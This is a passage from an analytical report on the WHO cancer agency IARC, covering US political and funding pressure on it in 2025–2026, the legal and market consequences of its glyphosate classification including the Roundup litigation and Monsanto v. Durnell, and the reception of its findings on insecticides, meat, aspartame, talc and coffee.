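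Some lost grants might have nothing to do with IARC's findings. In 2025 NIH stopped making new subawards, which are funds an American grant-holder passes on to a research partner, to foreign institutions, according to EHN's *Trump's NIH blocks U.S. scientists from channeling funds to overseas research partners*. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, cited accountability and national security, and the agency let existing agreements continue for the time being. IARC is a foreign institution, so this policy could have cost it money whatever its findings.

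### American delegates in Lyon

The Governing Council met on 27 and 28 May 2026. Julie Jolles, who spoke for the United States, congratulated IARC on its scientific achievements and on recruiting Egypt, Portugal and Saudi Arabia as members. She then urged the agency to avoid "politically charged terminology", including "equity", and to refer to biological sex instead of gender. She also wanted it to put objective research ahead of WHO's political agendas and the United Nations' development goals. Weiderpass welcomed the encouragement and noted the concerns.

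The minutes of the open sessions on 27 May record no American complaint about glyphosate, hazard classification or the Monographs. The US may have complained elsewhere, since the Council also met in private for over an hour that afternoon. In the open sessions, other countries said more about the programme than the US did. Germany said it used the Monographs as a scientific basis for regulation, and Belgium and Canada also supported them.

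Jolles also took a close interest in how IARC would be run in future. IARC's *Minutes of the Second Meeting* (2026) show that she opposed delaying a change to the formula for dues. She said 17 countries would pay more and five would pay less without the change, while only one would pay more and one less with it. She also asked for details about staff complaints of misconduct and wanted the Council to oversee investigations more closely.

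By the end of the day the US had a two-year seat on the new budget committee, and seats on a working group on IARC's finances and on the subcommittee that considers new members. It is strange for a country that is leaving to take these seats, although IARC's staff representatives spoke at the same meeting of a "possible withdrawal" by the US. The administration may not have decided whether to leave, or the diplomats in Lyon may have been following a different plan from officials in Washington.

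### The statement of 8 June

Twelve days later, the US government took a much harsher line. The State Department and the health department (HHS) issued a joint statement on the "preeminence" of the US government in regulating health risks for Americans. They accused IARC of findings that "often blur the line between hazard and true risk" and of advancing "politicized narratives", and claimed that its research was bringing diminishing returns. The statement announced no withdrawal or funding cut and didn't mention glyphosate. Its only example was red meat, which IARC puts in a lower group than tobacco.

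The complaint about hazard and risk has some basis, since IARC kept "risks" in the title of the series until 2019. But the statement makes the same mistake when it objects to classifications based on "limited or theoretical risks", since "limited" in IARC's scheme describes the evidence, not the risk.

The statement also calls for American institutions to make American regulatory decisions, which they already did. IARC has no power over EPA, which had rejected its conclusion on glyphosate for years, so this part of the statement changes nothing for regulators. American agencies have used the Monographs because they found them useful. IARC counts about 1,530 documents from US government bodies since 2005 that cite its work, including Food and Drug Administration guidance on impurities in medicines. IARC compiled that count to persuade Americans of the value of membership, but it is still evidence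 against the idea of a foreign body imposing its views.

The courts are a more likely target. The statement complains that people often cite IARC in "U.S. domestic legal contexts". Legal Newsline's *U.S. govt denounces WHO agency whose work fuels lawsuits* explains that plaintiffs' experts use the classifications to argue that a product can cause a disease, which plaintiffs must establish early in a case. The article suggests that the statement may lead judges to give IARC's findings less weight. A company's lawyers can quote the statement, but it contains no new evidence about any product, and judges don't have to defer to a press release.

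The statement is an odd one for this health department to sign. Its secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., was on the trial team that won a $289 million verdict against Monsanto in 2018, which the courts later reduced. The department had also commissioned the NIEHS reviews of glyphosate that came out in November, so the administration was dismissing IARC's hazard findings while its own scientists worked on a similar one. President Trump's order to promote glyphosate production, four months earlier, also conflicted with Kennedy's past work.

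### How IARC has responded

IARC has mostly avoided a public fight. The responses listed in its risk register include "Avoid politicizing IARC" and keeping discussions on scientific and technical matters. It has also produced 30 reports, one for each member country, describing how that country benefits from membership. The American report cites studies that need data from several countries, such as one of more than 300,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the US.

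The Governing Council also decided that when IARC prepares a new budget, it will now put the dues of any country in "prolonged arrears" into a separate reserve. IARC can't spend that money until the country has paid and the Council has decided how to use it. A country is in prolonged arrears when it owes at least as much as its total dues for the two preceding years.

Iran already met that definition in early 2026. The US did not, because it owed all of its dues for 2025 but only part of those for one earlier year. If it paid nothing in 2026, it would owe €4.5 million at the start of 2027, more than the €3.3 million in dues for the two preceding years. IARC would then have to assume it would get no money from the US when preparing its 2028–2029 budget.

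The reserve sensibly keeps IARC from hiring people with money that may never arrive, but it doesn't replace that money. IARC also had a problem with unpaid dues before the latest dispute. In May 2024 the Council had to move €4.2 million from its special fund to cover them, and two years later none of that money had come back.

The new budget committee advises the Council on money, staffing and oversight. It has seven member countries, including the US, Brazil, China and Russia, plus the Council's chair. It also reviews countries whose arrears are large enough for them to lose their vote, so the US may take part in discussing its own debt. The committee has no role in choosing or classifying agents, but it could affect the Monographs indirectly by recommending where to make cuts.

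Other members have offered some help. Germany promised an extra €600,000 for 2026 and Brazil about €100,000, which together would cover a little over 40% of one year's American dues. Luis Felipe Ribeiro Pinto, one of Brazil's delegates, argued that the agency could resist "commercial pressures" only if its finances were independent too, though he did not name a company or a country (IARC's minutes).

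This generosity has limits. Austria said it could not accept paying more because Iran had left, and the same objection would apply to the much larger shortfall left by the US. The Council also created a cheaper class of membership to attract very small and poor countries. Each would pay roughly €310,000 a year at 2026 rates, so IARC would need five or six of them to replace the US dues, and none would bring a research agency comparable to the NIH.

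The shortage of money has already affected IARC's staff. Their representatives told the Council that the agency had abolished senior scientific posts before the end of 2025 and that four long-serving colleagues had left as a result. More than half of those who answered a staff survey disagreed that morale was high. The US is only part of the cause. Members refuse to raise the budget in line with inflation, and other countries are also behind with their dues. At the end of 2025 members owed €10.2 million, of which the US owed €2.8 million and Iran €4.2 million.

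### Did the pressure change any classification?

No classification is known to have changed because of American pressure. Glyphosate stayed in Group 2A through both rounds. IARC revised its Preamble in 2019, a year after the House hearing, but kept the rule its critics most wanted to change, that panels judge hazard and leave risk to others.

IARC also kept evaluating contentious subjects, which suggests that the first round of threats didn't frighten it. Between 2020 and 2025 its panels evaluated aspartame, talc, firefighting, petrol and two of the long-lasting industrial chemicals known as PFAS. Most of these matter to large industries, and several were bound to interest American lawyers. Three panels met in 2025 and issued new or updated classifications for 12 agents. One panel put petrol in Group 1. Another put atrazine in the same group as glyphosate, ten months after Trump ordered the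 US out of WHO.

The evidence about the second round is much weaker because IARC plans so far ahead. It announced the atrazine evaluation in September 2024, before the US election, so the cuts and the June statement came too late to influence that choice. If IARC had become more timid about what it evaluates, the change would probably show first in the agents it announces for 2027 and beyond, and in the next advisory group's recommendations.

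Even then it would be difficult to prove, because nobody records the agent that a nervous official decided not to put forward, or the American scientist who turned down an invitation because her employer might object. A drop in the number of Monographs would be easier to see, and is the change IARC has planned for. But lost American grants, unpaid dues elsewhere or inflation could cause that drop, and the count alone wouldn't show which was responsible.

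The effect of US pressure may be easier to see in the next revision of the Preamble. Weiderpass told the Council in May that her staff were preparing for one, if they could find the money. The American Chemistry Council tried and failed in 2018 to have dose and route of exposure written into the classifications. The US government now makes much the same complaint, and it is also behind with its dues.

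## What did the glyphosate classification change in law and in the market?

The glyphosate classification had legal consequences because rules that IARC did not write already used its findings. California law names the agency, and American courts let expert witnesses cite it.

### California's list

Proposition 65, which California voters approved in 1986, requires the state to publish a list of chemicals known to cause cancer, and requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to one. One way onto the list is through the state's labour code, under which the state must list the chemicals that IARC identifies as causing cancer in humans or laboratory animals, without reviewing the science again. IARC's 2015 panel had graded the animal evidence on glyphosate "sufficient", so California had to list it, and did so in 2017.

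California considered dose only after it had put glyphosate on its public list of carcinogens. A business doesn't have to warn about exposures too small to pose a significant risk, and the state set the limit for glyphosate at 1,100 micrograms a day. In setting it, state officials did part of the risk assessment that IARC leaves to others.

The compulsory warning never took effect. Monsanto and farm groups sued, and a federal judge blocked it in February 2018, a few months before businesses would have had to comply. In 2019 EPA announced that it would not approve labels claiming that glyphosate is known to cause cancer (Aidala, Burchi and Hansen, 2026, *Unpacking the Consequences of the Decision in Monsanto Company v. Durnell*). On 7 November 2023 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the warning violated the companies' right to free speech. The judges decided that it was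 not "purely factual and uncontroversial", the kind of statement that American governments can fairly easily make a business print.

The companies had to show only that the claim was controversial, not that glyphosate was safe, and the regulators who disagreed with IARC had given them plenty of evidence of the controversy. Glyphosate is still on California's list, but without the warning the listing has lost most of its practical effect.

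### The first lawsuits

In the United States, a plaintiff who blames a product for a cancer has to prove that the product can cause the disease in people (general causation) and that it caused the plaintiff's case (specific causation). Plaintiffs used IARC's finding to argue general causation. A judge checks whether an expert's method is reliable before a jury hears the evidence, and an expert who agrees with a WHO agency's panel is hard to dismiss as fringe. The finding is little help with specific causation because it doesn't cover dose.

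Vince Chhabria, the judge in charge of the combined federal Roundup cases, ruled in July 2018 that plaintiffs could not rely on the classification alone, because a hazard finding does not establish whether glyphosate causes cancer at the doses people receive. He thought the evidence from studies of people was rather weak, but he allowed three of the plaintiffs' experts, including Portier, to testify.

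The first three trials all took place in California, and Monsanto lost each of them.

| Plaintiff | Verdict | Compensation | Punitive damages | Total after judges reduced it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dewayne Johnson, school groundskeeper | August 2018 | $39 million | $250 million | $20.5 million |
| Edwin Hardeman, home user | March 2019 | $5 million | $75 million | $25 million |
| Alva and Alberta Pilliod, home users | May 2019 | $55 million | $2 billion | $87 million |

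Punitive damages, which punish a company for its conduct, made up about 96% of the $2.4 billion these juries awarded. The jurors had heard about Monsanto's internal emails as well as IARC's finding. The classification probably helped get the cases in front of a jury, but anger at Monsanto better explains the size of the awards.

Monsanto did better in some of the later trials. Only a couple of dozen cases have reached a jury (Lieb, *Court approves $7.25 billion settlement with Bayer*, 2026), and a dozen juries have found for plaintiffs (The Regulatory Review, *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme*, 2026). A loss could still be very expensive, as when one Georgia jury awarded $2.1 billion.

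### Two hundred thousand claims

People have made about 200,000 Roundup claims against Bayer, which took over the lawsuits when it bought Monsanto. That number doesn't measure how many people glyphosate has harmed. Roughly 80,000 Americans are diagnosed with non-Hodgkin lymphoma each year, and millions have used Roundup, so lawyers could have found many users with the disease even if the weedkiller had harmed nobody.

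Bayer agreed to pay between $10.1 billion and $10.9 billion to settle more than 100,000 of the claims, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *Court Approves Second Roundup® (Glyphosate) Settlement* (2026). That is less than $109,000 per claim, before lawyers' fees. Bayer said it settled because continued litigation could mean more advertising to recruit plaintiffs, more than twenty trials a year and unpredictable juries. A company might settle for those reasons whether or not its product causes cancer, so the payments are not evidence for IARC's conclusion.

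About 65,000 claims remained in 2026. On 17 February Bayer proposed to settle most of them, along with future claims, for up to $7.25 billion over as long as 21 years. The deal covers people exposed to Roundup before 17 February who have non-Hodgkin lymphoma or are diagnosed with it within 16 years after the deal takes effect, according to RTTNews' *Court Approves Roundup Settlement As Bayers Advances Strategy To Contain Litigation* (2026).

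Payments depend on age, illness and how the person used the product. Farm, industrial or turf workers with long exposure and an aggressive cancer diagnosed before age 60 would get an average of $165,000. People diagnosed at 78 or older would get an average of $10,000. Bayer admits no liability.

The Supreme Court had agreed to hear Bayer's main defence and would rule by the summer, so both sides were hedging against a loss there. Bayer's *Missouri court grants preliminary approval of Roundup™ class settlement* gives 4 June as the original deadline for leaving the settlement. The Court ruled three weeks later, so on that timetable claimants had to choose between a modest but certain payment and a lawsuit that might soon be worthless.

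### Monsanto v. Durnell

John Durnell had used Roundup for about 20 years when doctors diagnosed him with non-Hodgkin lymphoma (NHL). A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million on a failure-to-warn claim, agreeing that Monsanto should have put a cancer warning on the label. Monsanto argued that federal law barred the claim because EPA had approved the label without a warning. Most lower courts had rejected this argument, but one federal appeals court had accepted it, and the Supreme Court took Durnell's case to settle the disagreement.

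On 25 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for Monsanto in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell*. The case depended on FIFRA, the federal pesticide law. Under FIFRA, no one may sell a pesticide until EPA has registered it, and EPA must first decide that the label carries every warning necessary to protect health. The maker then has to use that label until EPA approves or requires a change. FIFRA also forbids states to impose any labelling requirement "in addition to or different from" the federal ones.

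Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, treated the approved label as a federal requirement, so federal law obliged Monsanto to sell Roundup without a cancer warning. Earlier cases had established that a duty enforced by a state court counts as a state requirement. Durnell's claim would have made Monsanto add a warning, so it would have imposed a "different" requirement, which FIFRA overrides. Kavanaugh argued that otherwise a company could face enormous damages for doing what the government had told it to do.

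Kavanaugh relied heavily on a 2008 medical device case, in which the Court had treated approval by the US Food and Drug Administration as a federal requirement under a nearly identical clause. A 2005 pesticide case was harder to fit with his position, because the Court had allowed the possibility of failure-to-warn claims over a product that stunted crops. He replied that EPA had not checked how well that product worked, whereas it does check whether pesticides are safe.

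Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch. She thought the relevant federal requirement was FIFRA's ban on selling "misbranded" pesticides, including those whose labels lack a necessary warning. Missouri's rule requires the same thing, so it adds nothing to the federal requirement. Under FIFRA, registration is never a defence to a charge of misbranding, only initial evidence that the maker has complied. In her view, EPA's approval could be wrong, and a jury was entitled to find that it was.

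Jackson's best example involved Roundup itself. In 1999 EPA approved a label for a ready-to-use version, then found that the product could leak onto people who followed the directions. EPA fined Monsanto for misbranding even though the company was using the approved label. The government had told the Court that EPA doesn't bring that kind of case. Kavanaugh did not discuss the example, but argued that even if EPA did bring such a case, the rule about registration would apply only to EPA's enforcement and not to lawsuits in state courts.

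Jackson was less convincing when she said that Monsanto could easily have added a cancer warning. She pointed to at least six times that EPA had let manufacturers add state-specific cancer warnings without its prior approval, including one involving another Bayer subsidiary. But those warnings were for other products, and EPA had announced in 2019 that it would reject wording as strong as California's on glyphosate labels.

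The dispute did not follow the Court's usual ideological lines, and the federal government changed its position between administrations. The Biden administration had thought that FIFRA did not preempt such claims, according to The Regulatory Review, while the Trump administration supported Bayer.

None of the justices decided whether glyphosate causes cancer. Kavanaugh described EPA's repeated finding that it probably doesn't, and noted that other regulators agree. But his argument depends on EPA's authority over the label, and would hold even if EPA were mistaken. He also cited the 2022 appeals court ruling that threw out EPA's interim decision on glyphosate, but that ruling didn't change the result because the label was still the one EPA had approved.

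The decision therefore left EPA, rather than juries, to decide whether Monsanto must print a cancer warning. Anyone may petition the agency with new evidence and may ask a court to review a refusal. EPA is currently reassessing glyphosate and could require a warning as a result.

### Which claims survive

*Durnell* ends the most successful type of Roundup claim, lawsuits that blame Monsanto for leaving a cancer warning off an EPA-approved label. The Court has since sent back a $28 million award to a California man for reconsideration, as Law360's *High Court Sends Back $28M Roundup Verdict After Durnell* reports.

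Plaintiffs can still try to argue that Roundup had a defective design, or that Monsanto was negligent or committed fraud. The Court did not address claims about aspects of a product other than its label, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *SCOTUS*. The Regulatory Review is less accurate in saying that the majority expressly allowed claims other than failure to warn, because the opinion contains no such statement. Bayer argues that *Durnell* also rules out design-defect and negligence claims, and plaintiffs' lawyers disagree, according to The Straits Times' *Bayer wins Roundup weedkiller cancer trial while awaiting settlement ruling*.

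The first trial after the ruling, held in St Louis, concerned three women's claims that Roundup was unreasonably dangerous and that Monsanto had been negligent. One of the women had died before the trial began. On 29 October 2026 the jury unanimously found for Monsanto. The verdict doesn't bind other juries, but it suggests that these cases may be much harder to win without the claim about the label.

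The ruling also made the settlement look better to claimants. Judge Timothy Boyer approved it on 20 November, noting that Bayer might have filed for bankruptcy protection if he had refused. The deal includes $600 million for lawyers. Gerson Smoger, a lawyer who opposed it, objected that it denies future patients any chance of punitive damages for decades while Roundup stays on the market. An appeal is possible and would suspend further payments.

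Proposition 65 warnings on pesticides are now more likely to be struck down. The Court did not rule on Proposition 65 in *Durnell*, but its reasoning seems to cover warnings that a state requires on pesticide labels. Aidala and colleagues write as if the decision had already struck down the Proposition 65 warnings.

Other products may be affected too. Kavanaugh listed similar clauses in several federal laws, including the meat inspection law. Processed meat is in IARC's Group 1, so a state that wanted a cancer warning on bacon would face much the same argument.

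Congress could reverse the ruling by rewriting FIFRA. Chellie Pingree, a Democrat from Maine, and Thomas Massie, a Republican from Kentucky, introduced a bill to do so immediately after the ruling, but The Regulatory Review says it has no chance of passing.

### What governments did

Under the Court's ruling, a state cannot require a warning about glyphosate, but it can still ban its sale. FIFRA lets states regulate the sale and use of pesticides, and Kavanaugh noted that a state could ban one altogether. A ban is much harder to pass than a warning requirement, though, because farmers who could live with a warning would fight it.

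European Union governments argued in 2017 over whether to renew glyphosate's approval, which was about to expire. The European Commission had earlier proposed renewing it for up to 15 years, but reduced this to five after failing to win enough support. On 27 November, 18 of the 28 governments voted for the five-year renewal. They represented 65.7% of the EU's population, just above the required 65%. Germany's vote was decisive. It had abstained in earlier votes, but this time its agriculture minister voted in favour over the environment minister's objections.

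At the next renewal, in 2023, governments twice failed to reach a large enough majority for or against, which left the decision to the Commission. It approved glyphosate for ten more years but prohibited spraying to dry out crops before harvest. IARC's finding probably helped to shorten the first renewal, since it gave campaigners a respected source to cite. But the EU's own agencies had found no reason to refuse approval, and both times the EU followed their conclusion and renewed it.

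National bans on glyphosate have had little success in Europe. Austria's parliament voted for one in 2019, but it never took effect. Luxembourg banned glyphosate products from 2021, but a court annulled the ban two years later. France banned sales to home gardeners in 2019 under a law that covered most synthetic pesticides, so that change owed little to IARC. Outside Europe, Vietnam banned all use in 2021.

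In the United States, by contrast, President Trump signed an executive order on 18 February 2026, the day after Bayer proposed its settlement, directing the Secretary of Agriculture to take all steps necessary to encourage the production and use of glyphosate weedkillers. Its purpose was to protect food production and national security, which a government might value even if it accepted that glyphosate was a cancer hazard. Members of Congress have introduced bills to block the order.

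### Farms and gardens

Charles Benbrook estimated that farmers and other users applied about 826 million kilograms of glyphosate worldwide in 2014, the year before IARC's finding. That was more than ten times the amount in 1995, before glyphosate-tolerant crops arrived. In November 2026 Roundup was still the most widely used weedkiller in the world, according to WGCU's *Bayer reaches Roundup settlement that could cost the company billions* (2026).

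The classification clearly did not drive farmers away from glyphosate. But the product's rank doesn't show whether they now use somewhat more or less of it than in 2014. A modest change would be hard to attribute to IARC, because many weeds have become resistant to glyphosate, which gives farmers a reason to buy other chemicals whatever they think about cancer.

The US home-garden market changed much more. Bayer announced in 2021 that, starting in 2023, it would remove glyphosate from the weedkillers it sells to US households, citing the lawsuits rather than any safety concern. It has since replaced glyphosate in those products with other chemicals. Roundup for farmers and other professionals still contains glyphosate, according to Iowa Public Radio's *A judge approves Bayer's $7 billion nationwide Roundup settlement* (2026), so Aidala and colleagues overstate the change when they say that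 products sold as Roundup no longer contain it.

Bayer withdrew glyphosate from the US home lawn market, where it had many potential plaintiffs and could easily sell something else. Many of the claims came from people who had sprayed their own lawns. One of them, Bill Billings of Red Oak, Iowa, told Iowa Public Radio that he had used Roundup almost daily in the growing season. On health grounds, there was a stronger case for withdrawing it from farms, since farm workers probably get the highest doses. Bayer did consider leaving the US farm market too, because of the cost of the litigation.

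Gardeners are safer as a result only if the replacements are less harmful, and IARC's evaluation of glyphosate contains no information about that.

Bayer had set aside $16 billion for Roundup cases before the latest settlement, which could bring the total above $23 billion, more than a third of the roughly $63 billion it paid for Monsanto. Few findings without legal force have probably cost a company so much, although Monsanto's own conduct added substantially to the total. Farmers kept buying glyphosate throughout, with the approval of regulators in the United States and the EU. The Supreme Court eventually stopped juries from requiring a warning but left IARC's classification untouched. Bayer may still be paying people with non-Hodgkin lymphoma in the late 2040s.

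## Were other classifications attacked in the same way?

The panel that classified glyphosate in March 2015 also classified four insecticides, malathion, diazinon, parathion and tetrachlorvinphos, that week. Blair chaired the whole meeting, Portier attended as an invited specialist, and the same rules applied to all five chemicals. Critics mostly left the other four findings alone, although anyone who objected mainly to the people or the method had as much reason to attack those too.

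### Four insecticides from the same meeting

| Insecticide | Evidence in humans | Evidence in animals | Group | Status in 2015 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malathion | Limited (non-Hodgkin lymphoma, prostate cancer) | Sufficient | 2A | In wide use |
| Diazinon | Limited (non-Hodgkin lymphoma, leukaemia, lung cancer) | Limited | 2A | Restricted in the US and EU |
| Parathion | Inadequate | Sufficient | 2B | Banned or restricted almost everywhere |
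| Tetrachlorvinphos | Inadequate | Sufficient | 2B | Banned in the EU, used in American flea collars |

The evidence on malathion and diazinon was no easier to defend than the evidence on glyphosate. According to *Carcinogenicity of tetrachlorvinphos, parathion, malathion, diazinon, and glyphosate*, case-control studies in three countries linked malathion to non-Hodgkin lymphoma, but the large American cohort of pesticide applicators showed no increase. Critics emphasised the same contrast for glyphosate. Diazinon raised tumour rates only in male mice and rats given the low dose, so the panel needed strong mechanistic evidence to put it in Group 2A. The cohort showed more lung cancer with heavier diazinon use, but studies of other populations had not reproduced the result.

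The industry knew about these findings, since Cheminova, a Danish company that made malathion, had an observer at the meeting, as Monsanto did. Yet Saunders, in *Don't let Monsanto deny glyphosate carcinogenicity!*, wrote that the other four evaluations seemed to have drawn "little or no comment". He was campaigning against Monsanto and writing only months after the meeting, so his word alone is weak evidence.

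Events in California support him. The law required the state to list glyphosate, malathion, parathion and tetrachlorvinphos as carcinogens because the panel had graded the animal evidence on all four "sufficient". California listed the three insecticides in 2016. Monsanto sued in January of that year to keep glyphosate off the list, and the state did not add it until July 2017.

Other experts disagreed with IARC about the insecticides too. The FAO/WHO meeting that cleared glyphosate residues in food in May 2016 also cleared residues of malathion and diazinon. Official bodies can evidently contradict IARC without starting a public fight.

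The commercial stakes were much higher for glyphosate than for the four insecticides. EPA estimated that Americans used about 20 million pounds of organophosphate insecticides of all kinds in 2012, compared with roughly 280 million pounds of glyphosate on farms alone. Governments had already restricted three of the four insecticides, and IARC attributed most of the limits on parathion to its toxicity to wildlife and people. Monsanto sold both glyphosate and the crops engineered to survive it, while nobody sold seed that depended on any of the four insecticides.

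Litigation also differed, but it can't explain how the fight over glyphosate began, because Monsanto had planned its response before the panel met and the big wave of Roundup lawsuits came after the finding. The lawsuits do help explain why the fight lasted so long and became so personal.

One scientific difference matters somewhat. The panel could use the cohort's newer results on insecticides but not its newer results on glyphosate, which later gave critics their best argument. But that argument became public only in 2017, two years after the attacks began.

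### Processed and red meat

In October 2015, seven months after the glyphosate meeting, 22 experts from 10 countries evaluated meat. They put processed meat in Group 1 based on studies of colorectal cancer. They put red meat in Group 2A because the evidence in people was limited but the mechanistic evidence was strong (IARC, 2015). Some studies also linked red meat to pancreatic and prostate cancer, according to PAHO's *IARC evaluates consumption of red meat and processed meat*.

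The choice to evaluate meat was less contentious than it might have been. According to IARC's *General Remarks*, the 2014 advisory group gave meat high priority because of the large literature on colorectal cancer. Portier had chaired that group, but his name rarely comes up in the argument over meat.

The panel was divided on processed meat. Its published summary says "a majority" found the evidence sufficient, and David Klurfeld, a panel member from the US Department of Agriculture, later criticised the decision in public. Opponents of the glyphosate finding had no dissenting panel member to quote.

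The meat industry had a lot to lose. AFP's *Sausages, ham cause cancer, red meat 'probably' too* (2015) cites a UN projection that world meat production would double by 2050. The North American Meat Institute, a trade association, accused IARC's panel of having "tortured the data to ensure a specific outcome". Australia's agriculture minister, Barnaby Joyce, called the comparison of sausages with cigarettes a farce, and his German counterpart told people not to fear an occasional bratwurst. The Vegan Society, quoted by AFP, treated the finding as another reason to give up animal protein.

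News reports encouraged the comparison with cigarettes. Reuters' *Processed meat can cause cancer, red meat probably can* (2015) said that processed meat had joined a list containing tobacco, asbestos and diesel fumes. WHO put out a clarification within days. According to *WHO clarifies meat-and-cancer report* (Nestle, 2015), WHO said IARC was not asking people to stop eating processed meat, and that eating less could reduce their risk. The meat industry quickly got a "clarification" from WHO, as Monsanto had hoped to do for glyphosate, but the classification did not change.

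Over the next two weeks, sales of packaged bacon and sausages in British supermarkets were more than a tenth lower than a year earlier. The outcry soon faded. In 2019 a group of academics reviewed the evidence again and advised adults to keep eating meat as before, though they called this a weak recommendation based on low-certainty evidence. Their disagreement with IARC was mostly about what people should do, a question IARC had not tried to settle.

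No wave of cancer lawsuits followed, probably because plaintiffs would struggle to identify a company to sue. Someone with colorectal cancer has usually eaten meat from dozens of producers, whereas a gardener who used Roundup knows which company made it.

Opponents of other IARC findings still ridicule the agency by citing its classification of meat, although such comparisons don't show whether the evidence on a particular weedkiller is good. Monsanto had already pointed out in 2015 that Group 2A contained barbers' work and shift work. According to Health Policy Watch's *US EPA Dismisses WHO Cancer Agency Determination*, EPA added red meat and very hot drinks to these examples when it dismissed the atrazine finding in 2025, in the same terms as the manufacturer Syngenta. HHS's *Joint Statement on Preeminence of US Government Regulating Health Risks for Americans* used red meat in the same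 way in 2026.

### Aspartame

Aspartame is a sweetener found in many diet drinks. In June 2023 a Working Group put it in Group 2B ("possibly carcinogenic"), with limited evidence that it causes liver cancer in people. That evidence came from a few cohort studies that recorded how many artificially sweetened drinks people consumed. People who drink them may differ from those who don't in weight, diet and rates of diabetes.

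The animal evidence came from the Ramazzini Institute, which later ran the disputed glyphosate experiment on rats. The panel had doubts about the design and interpretation of the institute's studies and graded the evidence only "limited". David Zaruk, a critic of IARC quoted by Legal Newsline, has stressed the ties between some IARC scientists and the Collegium Ramazzini, a scientific society connected with the institute. Those ties did not lead this panel to accept the institute's work uncritically.

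IARC published its aspartame finding on 14 July 2023. The same day, the Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives published its own review and kept the acceptable daily intake at 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, or 2,800 milligrams for a 70-kilogram adult. A can of diet drink contains roughly 200 to 300 milligrams of aspartame, so that adult would have to drink 9 to 14 cans a day to reach the limit, assuming no aspartame from other food.

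The joint release was deliberate. Japan's health ministry had asked WHO in March to coordinate the two reviews to avoid confusing the public. The request didn't require IARC to change its conclusion. Consumers learned about the possible hazard and the official limit together. After the glyphosate finding, they had to wait eight months for EFSA's verdict and more than a year for the FAO/WHO committee's.

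Trade associations for sweeteners and soft drinks objected anyway. After news of the classification leaked two weeks early, they said that IARC was not a food safety body and would mislead consumers. The US Food and Drug Administration disagreed that the studies supported even the label "possibly carcinogenic". But the companies could now quote a WHO-linked committee that had left their product's limit unchanged, so they had little to gain from a long campaign against IARC.

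Members of the other committee received the sharpest personal criticism. U.S. Right to Know reported that at least six of them had ties to the International Life Sciences Institute, the research body funded largely by companies. Aspartame remains in Group 2B, and the limit is unchanged.

The weaker classification may explain the milder reaction as much as the joint release does. Companies can accept "possibly carcinogenic" (Group 2B) more easily than "probably carcinogenic", and Monsanto had expected Group 2B for glyphosate.

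### Talc

Talc is a soft mineral used in cosmetics, paper, plastics and body powder. In 2006 an IARC panel put genital use of talc-based body powder in Group 2B, and inhaled talc free of asbestos in Group 3. In June 2024 a new panel put talc as a whole in Group 2A. It found limited evidence that talc causes ovarian cancer in people, sufficient evidence that it causes cancer in animals, and strong mechanistic evidence, some of it from human cells.

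A pooled analysis of case-control studies in 2013 found that women who had used powder on their genitals had 24% higher odds of ovarian cancer. A later analysis of four American cohorts, with about 250,000 women, found an increase of only 8%, with a confidence interval that just included zero. Case-control and cohort studies each have the same weakness for talc as for glyphosate. Some talc also contained asbestos, a known cause of ovarian cancer, and the panel could not exclude contamination in most of the studies.

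Unlike with glyphosate, the legal claims came before the classification. More than 60,000 people had brought claims against Johnson & Johnson, the American maker of the best-known baby powder, before the 2024 panel met. Six weeks before the meeting, the company proposed to settle most of the claims for about $6.5 billion over 25 years, through the bankruptcy of a subsidiary. A judge rejected the plan in March 2025.

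Zaruk told Legal Newsline that the glyphosate and talc lawsuits would never have happened "had IARC been a responsible research agency". IARC's 2024 finding on talc can't have caused the lawsuits filed before it. The 2006 finding may have helped cause them, since plaintiffs cited it, but they also had epidemiological studies going back to 1982 and evidence of asbestos in some powders. A classification doesn't guarantee success in court either. Judges have thrown out some cases built on IARC findings, according to Legal Newsline, which is generally hostile to this litigation.

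In 2023 a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary sued four doctors who had published papers linking cosmetic talc to mesothelioma, another cancer, and who had testified for plaintiffs. The doctors were not on IARC's panel, and the lawsuits came before the panel met. The company was already fighting over the evidence in court when IARC's finding added to it.

The talc finding itself met less resistance than the glyphosate finding had. Johnson & Johnson had already stopped selling talc-based baby powder, in North America in 2020 and worldwide in 2023, so it had no sales of the powder to protect. It also lacked Monsanto's most effective argument, that regulators disagreed with IARC. In September 2024, ECHA's committee concluded that talc met the criteria for Category 1B, the category it had rejected for glyphosate. IARC still classifies talc in Group 2A.

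### Coffee

In 1991 an IARC panel put coffee in Group 2B because studies had linked it to bladder cancer. Coffee drinkers at the time were more likely to smoke, and smoking causes bladder cancer, so smoking could have explained the link. In May 2016 a new panel reviewed more than 1,000 studies of people and animals and moved coffee to Group 3 ("not classifiable"). The better studies showed no consistent link with bladder cancer. They also suggested that coffee does not cause cancers of the breast, prostate or pancreas, and that people who drink it have less cancer of the liver and womb.

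IARC can therefore lower a classification when better evidence becomes available, and it had done so before coffee. In 1998 the panel that put atrazine in Group 3 also moved the sweetener saccharin from Group 2B to Group 3, because saccharin caused bladder tumours in rats through a mechanism that does not operate in people.

But coffee was an easy test of IARC's willingness to revise a classification. Different people had made the old one 25 years earlier, so nobody had to admit a recent mistake, and the coffee industry welcomed the change. Downgrading glyphosate would be much harder, because IARC's supporters would suspect it of giving in to Bayer or the US government, whatever the evidence.

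The industry then used IARC's work in its own defence, so businesses evidently do not always object to IARC's authority. In 2018 a California judge ruled that coffee sellers had to warn customers about acrylamide, a probable carcinogen that forms when the beans roast. The state relied heavily on IARC's 2016 review when it responded in 2019 with a rule exempting coffee from the warning.

### The tobacco precedent

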